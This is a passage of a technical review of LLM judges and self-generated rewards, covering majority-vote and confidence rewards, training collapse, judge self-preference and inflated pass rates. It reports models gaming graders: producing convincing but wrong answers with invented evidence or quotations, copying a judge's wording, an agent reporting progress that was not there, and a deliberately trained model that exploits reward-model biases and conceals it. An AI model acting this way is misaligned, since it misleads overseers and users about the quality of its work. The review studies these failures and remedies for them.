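A is the judge's accuracy on the criteria. The copy's error, e, is the average distance between its score and the score it should have given, divided by 4. If the judge gets three criteria out of four right, the copy should give it 3, so a score of 4 would be an error of 0.25. This error appears twice in the formula because training depends on the difference between two judgments' scores, and both scores can be wrong.

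For Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, V was highest around step 130 of 200:

| Measure | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Copy's average error (0–4 scale) | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| V, calculated from these two | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy on all criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Agreement with doctors on HealthBench criteria | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
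| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Accuracy on the difficult criteria was still rising at the end of training, so a developer watching only that figure would have trained for too long. By then, the copy had become lenient and gave 3 or 4 to mediocre judgments, much as the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding had drifted towards high scores. The copy also sometimes invented quotations to justify its scores.

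At the chosen stopping points, validation accuracy had risen by 12.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 5.2 for Gemma-4-E4B and 3.9 for Qwen3.6-27B. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the same 100 prompts were used to choose when to stop training. Gains on three separate accuracy benchmarks were smaller, between 0.9 and 3.7 points, but they are more convincing because those benchmarks were not used for training or for choosing the stopping point.

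The researchers conclude that the judge and its copy need to improve together, but their results only partly support this. When the copy kept its original weights, the judge's best validation accuracy was 62.7 per cent, far below the full method's 73.7. But the judge reached 85.0 per cent on HealthBench, close to the full method's 85.9, and did equally well on summaries. Replacing the copy with a larger outside model improved results on two benchmarks but made them much worse on HealthBench.

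To find out whether the better judge would also produce a better policy, Liu and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter judge label preference pairs, before and after its training. They then used DPO to train a 27-billion-parameter model on each set:

| Policy | Science questions (GPQA) | Following guidelines (GuideBench) | Business procedures (SOP-Maze) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.9 | 83.9 | 34.3 |
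| Pairs from the untrained judge | 79.0 | 83.9 | 35.0 |
| Pairs from the trained judge | 81.5 | 85.5 | 36.7 |

The trained judge's labels gave better results on all three tests, by 1.6 to 2.4 points, even though the policy was three times the judge's size. This is direct evidence that improving a judge can improve the policy trained on its preferences. The policy gained 1.6 points over its starting version on GuideBench and 2.4 on SOP-Maze, but only 0.6 on GPQA, which could easily be chance. The experiment did not use the improved policy as a judge, so it did not test whether improving the policy's answers also improved its judging.

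## Rewards from the model's own agreement and confidence

A model can also score its own responses without writing a judgment. If a question has a short final answer, the model can answer it many times and treat the most common answer as correct. The model's confidence in each response can also serve as the reward. Neither method needs labels, and in some experiments the early gains came close to those from training on the true answers. With longer training, however, training often collapses with either method.

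### Majority voting as a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. The researchers keep 32 of the responses for training. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
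4. GRPO updates the model, and the updated model votes in the next round.

The results for two of their models, as average accuracy per attempt, were:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: before | After | Llama 3.1 8B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
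| GPQA (science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so scores on it are noisy. But training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also raised its scores on the others, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

### Confidence as a reward

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, drops the vote as well. At each point in a response, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Intuitor's reward, called self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. At one position it is:

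−(1/V) × [ln(V p₁) + ln(V p₂) + … + ln(V p_V)]

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p₁ to p_V are their probabilities. With only two tokens, a 50:50 split scores 0, a 90:10 split scores 0.51 and a 99:1 split scores 1.61. The reward for a response is the average score over its positions, and GRPO uses this reward instead of a correctness score.

Intuitor rewards a model for its own confidence, and relies on models being less confident when they lack the knowledge to solve a problem. Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent. Training on the true answers gave 63.6 per cent, as did training on the model's majority-vote answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training on the true mathematics answers lowered it to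 8.5. The researchers suggest that Intuitor carries over better to new tasks because it rewards the whole response and not just the final answer.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to each question, and takes so many votes that the likelier answer always wins. It is right 60 per cent of the time on an easy question and 40 per cent of the time on a hard one. If each update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(advantage) and rescales, its accuracy changes as follows:

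| Question | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Hard | 40% | 20% | 8% |

Average accuracy on the two questions stays at 50 per cent. If three questions in four are easy, it rises from 55 to 65 and then 71 per cent, and with more updates it approaches 75 per cent, the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. Voting is therefore another form of sharpening, applied to final answers, which helps when most majorities are right but entrenches the errors on the other questions.

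When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more votes makes that answer more likely to win, as with a judge's repeated verdicts. With 65 votes on the hard question, the right answer wins only 5 per cent of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between error due to a small number of votes and error due to a wrong majority, and note that the second kind generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Wrong majorities are a particular problem on complex reasoning tasks, according to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

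### Collapse to a single answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) tested how long a majority-vote reward keeps working. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 problems per step and 32 responses per problem. Each response that gave the majority answer received a reward of 1. They used three training sets and tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which it trained on. For comparison, they also trained it on the true answers.

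At its peak, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on average, whichever training set it used. When trained on either 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, it matched the best results from training on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three-quarters of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed, while training on the true answers continued to improve accuracy.

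As accuracy fell, the model's self-reward and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer "1". A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. Training for more than two passes through the MATH problems also caused a collapse.

This happens because, with many votes, the average reward on a question equals the share of responses that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time gets about 0.8, while a model that always answers "1" gets the maximum of 1. A model that solved every problem would also get 1, but always writing "1" is much easier to learn.

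The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a rise in reward from 0.8 to 1 would outweigh any KL divergence below 200. Once all the responses agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no gradient to reverse the change.

A single response can't earn the reward by switching to "1" if the others still agree on a different answer. The collapse therefore probably starts on hard problems, where answers are scattered and a few matching ones can win the vote. Shafayat and colleagues likewise suggest that, on a hard dataset, it is easier for a model to give consistent answers than to learn the task.

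A model can learn to give the same final answer to every question and still reason well. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while but collapsed after about 500 steps, and by step 846 its final answer to every question was 0. Its responses all agreed, so each one earned the full reward. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a certain concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0.

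Rahman and colleagues compared several small Qwen and Llama models and found that majority voting brought lasting gains only in a model specialised in mathematics. Training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in every setting they tried, after about 200 steps in one case. These results seem to conflict with the gains reported for Llama models by Zuo and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, but length of training may explain much of the difference, since a reward can work well in a short run and fail in a longer one.

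The size of the training set also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 itself, accuracy levelled off but didn't collapse. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each question, and the updates then stop. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the model can still raise its reward by agreeing with itself, which favours giving the same answer to every question.

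### Why wrong votes can still help

In the example with easy and hard questions, accuracy can't exceed that of the original majority vote. But on MATH-500, the majority vote of Zuo and colleagues' original model was right 66.4 per cent of the time, while a single response from the trained model was right 83.4 per cent of the time.

According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026), a wrong label does little harm unless the errors on many questions push the model's parameters in the same direction. This is because all questions share those parameters, and each update adds up the changes from a whole batch. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it.

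Suppose each of 100 questions contributes one useful step in a shared direction and one mistaken step in a random direction. The useful steps add up to 100, while the mistaken steps mostly cancel, leaving about 10. With 10,000 questions, the totals are 10,000 and about 100. If the mistaken steps also share a direction, they add up as fast as the useful ones, and a larger batch doesn't help.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the update that each of several rewards would produce from the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses. They compared each update's direction with that of the update from the true answers, correcting for the random choice of questions. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Estimates slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

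| Reward | Share of responses with the wrong reward | Agreement with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, with more errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.90 |
| A learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
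| Length of response | – | −0.42 |

Errors that depend on length always favour the same kind of response, so they add up. A confidence reward has a milder version of this problem because it favours confident responses to every question. The errors of majority voting were specific to each question and cancelled about as well as random noise. On four other models, the update from voting also pointed in the same direction as the update from the true answers.

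Training on some problems improved the model's answers to others. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the original model would correct by chance.

Training on the true answers still worked better. Over those 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with vote rewards and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors accumulated from step to step slightly faster than random ones would. They trained only one model, for far fewer than the 400 to 600 steps at which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak. The account explains the early gains and is consistent with the later collapse, since a model that answers "1" to everything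 makes the same error on every question.

### Gains from random rewards

Some of the apparent success may have little to do with voting. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

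The review describes three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits, or clips, how far one update can change a token's probability. With random rewards, this limit can make the updates favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen's maths models tend to reason in a style resembling computer code, which works well on these problems.
- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with such rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers.
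- **Model strength.** Other researchers argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, which they also found in strong models outside the Qwen family.

A later experiment suggests that contamination isn't the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts that combined a maths instruction with random tokens in place of a question. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. The results differed sharply when the researchers removed the instruction and left only the random tokens. The instruction alone seems to draw out useful behaviour, such as showing the working or using the right format, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

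These results weaken the evidence for majority voting, because both Zuo and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A gain on MATH-500 in that model does not show that the votes were informative. The gains Zuo and colleagues found in Llama models are better evidence, as is the success of Shafayat and colleagues on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

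### Preventing or delaying collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used the correct answers to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step.

They also tried two remedies that need no true answers. In one, the original model voted once on every problem, and the resulting labels stayed fixed. Training was stable and about as effective as with updated votes. Wilson and colleagues are less positive about fixed labels. In their experiments, the original model's labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's but moved the model much less in the direction that an update on true answers would.

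The other remedy was to train only on the one-third of problems where the original model's votes agreed most. The model did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and it did about as well as a model trained on true answers to the full set. Its self-reward quickly reached about 0.9, so more agreement could add little reward. The researchers warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

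*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases rewards on agreement between a model's answers to different wordings of the same question. Another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for responses to the other. An answer that depends on a quirk of the wording is less likely to earn a reward. However, a model that always answers 0 would still receive the full reward, and this version did collapse on DAPO problems.

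A second version takes its labels from a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of the model. At each step, the teacher's weights move between 1 and 0.01 per cent of the way towards the current model's, so a sudden shift to one answer does not immediately change the labels. This version stayed stable on DAPO. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training on DAPO | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
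|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.2% | 4.6% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 44.8% | 8.9% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 9.2% |
| Co-rewarding: rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 10.6% |
| Co-rewarding: slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 14.3% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 20.6% |

Rewards from the slow teacher worked better than rewards from true answers on the easy GSM8K problems, but much worse on the two harder tests. The starting score on GSM8K was very low, which suggests that some of the gain there came from learning the answer format.

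*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a response when its intermediate steps point to its own final answer rather than to the answers of other responses. This should lower the reward for a response that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0, provided some other response still answers 68.4. Once every response answers 0, the method has no other answer to compare with and counts the steps as consistent. It also rewards exploring less likely reasoning, partly to keep the responses varied.

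Additional training before reinforcement learning can also help. Rahman and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved substantially with majority-vote rewards. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

None of these methods can reliably correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by checking answers with an outside tool, so that a popular answer can lose the vote if it is wrong. The reward then depends on more than the model's agreement with itself, but the method works only where a tool can check the answer.

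## How training teaches models to convince a judge without being right

If some wrong answers look right to a judge, training can make those answers more common, so the score rises while accuracy stays the same. Two studies from 2024 gave early evidence of this. One found that language models favour their own writing, and the other found that people accepted more wrong answers after a model had trained on human feedback.

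### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses above equally good ones from other writers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. All three disproportionately chose their own.

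GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each to recognise its own writing, self-preference increased as recognition improved. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, though the researchers say the correlation does not prove it.

A judge may appear to prefer its own answers because, when it cannot solve a problem, it sometimes picks its own wrong answer more or less at random. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of chat prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1 per cent chance of winning, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across reruns of four earlier studies, this uncertainty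 accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. Some bias remained, but about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

Newer models still rank their own answers higher than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it, and all eight judges showed the bias. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias.

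That study compares the judges with one another, not with doctors, so it doesn't show which ranking was right. It also doesn't separate favouritism from shared mistakes, since a model that has learned a false claim about a drug may both write it and approve it. The cause makes little difference to training, because the false claim earns a reward either way.

Switching to a related model as the judge may not help, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own model family even when they score against a rubric. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges were less likely to favour their own worse answers when they reasoned at length before the verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues found little sign of this once they controlled for uncertainty.

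### People misled after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then judged whether the output was correct, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the output:

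| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. The faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

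Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The code cut the stories so short that the policy lacked the information to answer about 87 per cent of the questions. The reward model didn't see the story at all. With full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

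The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the same post. They said that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check it. Both points may be true, but results from training without the full story are weak evidence about ordinary training. They better support the narrower claim that training mostly rewards sounding right when neither the policy nor the judge has the information needed to tell right from wrong.

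The programming result is better supported. The cuts affected about a third of the problems, and the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. But a program earned the full reward by passing the two simplest tests, so many incorrect programs could earn it too.

### A check against hidden answers

In July 2026, Zhou tested the same failure with a language model as the judge:

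1. Qwen3-4B writes four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. It has to answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which keeps its accuracy low.
2. The same model judges each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. DPO trains the model on pairs in which it accepted one answer and rejected the other.
4. A program compares the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions with an answer key. Neither the policy nor the judge ever sees this key.

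Over three runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent on average, while the share that were correct went from 21 to 20 per cent.

Since the judge and the policy are the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge score answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 test questions, it accepted 65 per cent of the earlier wrong answers and 89 per cent of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The later wrong answers that it accepted were shorter on average, so added length does not explain the change. They were neatly set out but arithmetically wrong, much like answer B in the journey-time example.

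A control run used the same questions and algorithm but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy then stayed the same, which suggests that the judge's verdicts, not DPO, caused the inflated scores. This short training raised accuracy by only 3 points even with a perfect reward, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is less surprising than the rising pass rate.

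The failure is common but doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of the five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Errors that other judges also accept

An obvious response is to ask a different judge. Zhou had several score the Qwen3-4B answers, and the new mistakes fooled all of them more often than the old ones had:

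| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the same model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the best run for the panel of three. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65 per cent of the wrong answers after training.

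If the three judges had made unrelated mistakes, all three would still have accepted about 47 per cent of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Shared errors account for the other 8 points. The panel therefore failed mainly because each judge was easy to fool, and a panel of stricter judges might do better.

In training against the panel, an answer counted as good only if it satisfied all three judges. This training raised the share of wrong answers that passed the panel from 41 to 73 per cent. It also raised the share that passed a fourth judge, which had no part in the training, from 56 to 85 per cent.

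*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.13. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 test items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to identify cases where judges are likely to miss the same factual error, and to check the claims against evidence instead of trusting the vote.

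### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is then at + (1 − a)f. Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

The gap is at most 1 − a, because the second term can only reduce it and f cannot exceed 1. Suppose 20 answers out of 100 are right, and the judge accepts all of those and 90 per cent of the 80 wrong ones. It then passes 92 answers, 72 of them wrong, and the most it could wrongly pass is 80.

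The bound is nearly a truism, since a pass rate can't go above 100 per cent. It says how much room there is for inflated scores, not how much of that room training will use. In Zhou's experiments, training used most of it when accuracy was low:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
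| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

With reasoning on, the gap was small because few answers were wrong after training, but the judge still accepted 54 per cent of those wrong answers. On the factual questions, the judge was slightly too strict, and training did not inflate its scores.

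Switching off a model's reasoning is artificial, and current models rarely fail at school mathematics. But developers have most to gain from training on problems that a model often gets wrong, and those problems also leave the most room for inflated scores. A programming experiment supports this concern with reasoning left on and no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and picked the one it judged best. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 points but raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27 to 29 per cent.

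Changing the judge's strictness didn't solve the problem. On those same programs, a Llama judge rejected too many under a strict prompt and accepted far too many under a lenient one.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to redo the calculation and reject anything doubtful helped little. On the 128-question sample, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept a response only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent, although the judge could see the response both times.

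A judge improves when it works out its own answer independently, because it can then accept a wrong response only by arriving at the same wrong answer. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of the problems when it worked them out as a judge, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7 per cent. The rate of 71.9 per cent is about ten times that, so the judge must have relied on the answer it was shown during its supposed recalculation. Zheng and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2023, when GPT-4 made fewer marking errors after solving the problem first.

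Hiding the response until the judge had finished worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of right ones. Zhou also used these verdicts as the training reward, and in three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the drift, but accuracy stayed flat.

The remedy was also tested under unusually good conditions, because the judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems while the policy, with its reasoning switched off, got about 20 per cent right. A model that judges its own best work doesn't have this advantage. In the programming experiment, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

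A judge that checks the policy's answer against its own also fails if the two share a misconception. Both then reach the same wrong answer and the judge accepts it, just as majority voting selects a wrong answer when most votes favor it.

### Work with no single right answer

A judge can't grade an essay by writing its own and accepting only an exact match. Zhou suggests that the judge might instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading the response, but leaves this to future work.

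Reasoning alone does not make a judge safe on tasks without verifiable answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained some policies with reasoning judges and others with ordinary judges, then evaluated them all with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. Only the policies trained with reasoning judges scored well, but they did so by writing adversarial responses, which exploit weaknesses in how language models grade. These responses also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular chat benchmark graded by a language model. An experiment that uses a strong model's scores as ground truth therefore can't show from those scores alone that training improved quality.

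Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors that reward models make, to see whether auditors could find out. They first taught it about these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that the training had never rewarded. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) provides a version for other researchers to study, which exploits reward model biases and conceals that it does so. The original experiment shows that a model can learn a general tendency to tailor its work to a grader. It doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to this behaviour, because the researchers produced it deliberately.

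Sometimes the response doesn't contain the information the judge needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an AI agent repeatedly revise a piece of work and measured the effect with simulated users hidden from the agent. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56 per cent of them brought no gain or made things worse. The strongest judge read the full work, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts, but 44 per cent of the changes it accepted were harmful, and it rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements.

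On a second task, where success or failure was visible in the work itself, the same judge accepted no such false progress. This was a small pilot with simulated users, but the contrast suggests that a better judge would not have helped much on the first task without evidence of how users responded.

### Learning a judge's wording

The score can also rise because a system copies the judge's vocabulary. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that improved itself by rewriting its own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. One judge checked whether the system's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers. A rewritten prompt told the system to begin each explanation with stock phrases that used the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system was no more precise at finding faults in the contracts.

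No model's weights changed, so a KL penalty on training would not have applied. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical follow-up, argues that training, selecting among responses and rewriting prompts can all exploit the same mistakes in a judge. Limiting how far a system moves from its starting behaviour protects only partly, because the judge may make a serious mistake close to that starting point.

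A judge can overfit as well. Wahi's team tuned one to rate the quality of software on a five-point scale, and on a subset of 15 code directories it gave the same score as human engineers 80 per cent of the time. On the full set of 54, it did so 51.9 per cent of the time. If the 54 include those 15, it matched the engineers' scores on about 41 per cent of the other 39.

Part of the drop may come from a language model's labelling mistakes rather than from overfitting. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and the model, calibrated on their scores, labelled the other 39.

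Four attempts to improve the judge by rewriting its instructions brought no lasting gain, but having it write its reasons before its score, instead of after, raised agreement on the full set from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent with the same rubric.

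## Judges and policies updated together

A fixed judge becomes less useful as the policy changes, so several systems from 2025 and 2026 keep updating the judge, or its rubrics, while the policy trains. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this co-evolution, in which changes to the judge or the policy alter what the other has to learn next.

### How a fixed judge goes stale

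Gao and colleagues attributed most overoptimisation to responses unlike any the judge had learned from, and strong reward models still have this problem. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with several kinds of reward and tested it on twelve benchmarks. One reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading reward model that scores 86.4 per cent on RewardBench 2. The policy trained on this reward averaged 59.7 per cent, while policies trained with rubrics averaged between 66.7 and 69.3 per cent.

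The judge's scores can also stop separating the responses. If a policy gives response i probability pᵢ and the judge gives it score Eᵢ, the average score is the sum of pᵢEᵢ. Moving a small amount of probability ε from response j to response i changes that average by:

ε(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) uses this identity to argue that the training signal comes entirely from gaps between scores. If a judge gives the right journey time 0.8 and the wrong one 0.6, moving ten percentage points of probability from the wrong answer to the right one raises the average score by 0.02. If both get 0.8, the same move leaves the average unchanged. GRPO's rescaling can enlarge a small gap, along with any noise in it, but not a gap of zero.

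Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often all the responses in a group get the same score. They trained a model with the EvoLM method described below, which already updates its rubrics on a fixed schedule, and had it write a group of responses to each of 100 fixed prompts. The scores within a group were all equal for 27 to 32 per cent of prompts between steps 200 and 800, and for 44 per cent by step 1,000. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 per cent between steps 500 and 1,000.

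### Judges tied to checkable results

One way to update a judge safely is to keep testing it where the right verdict is known. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2, an open-weight model it released in 2025. For open-ended prompts, the model compares its own responses two at a time against rubrics, some of them written by people, and the results become its reward. The model also keeps learning as a critic from an outside signal, the verdicts of programs that check answers to tasks such as mathematics and code. The developers rely on this training to improve its judgement of writing and advice too. That may work for carelessness, such as missing a stated requirement, but it is less obvious that practice at catching arithmetic mistakes teaches a critic to recognise flattery.

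*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies the idea to mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which no program can check directly. A verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score. A verifier could give the right score while inventing problems, so a second check, called meta-verification, examines whether the reported problems are real. The verifier provides the reward for the proof-writing model, which also learns to find and fix faults in its own proof before submitting it.

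As the writer improves, its proofs get harder to check. The developers therefore use more computation to check the difficult ones, and the results become new training labels for the verifier. The first labels came from human experts, who scored a set of proofs at the start. Later labels come from the models themselves, so an error that repeated checks miss can enter the training data.

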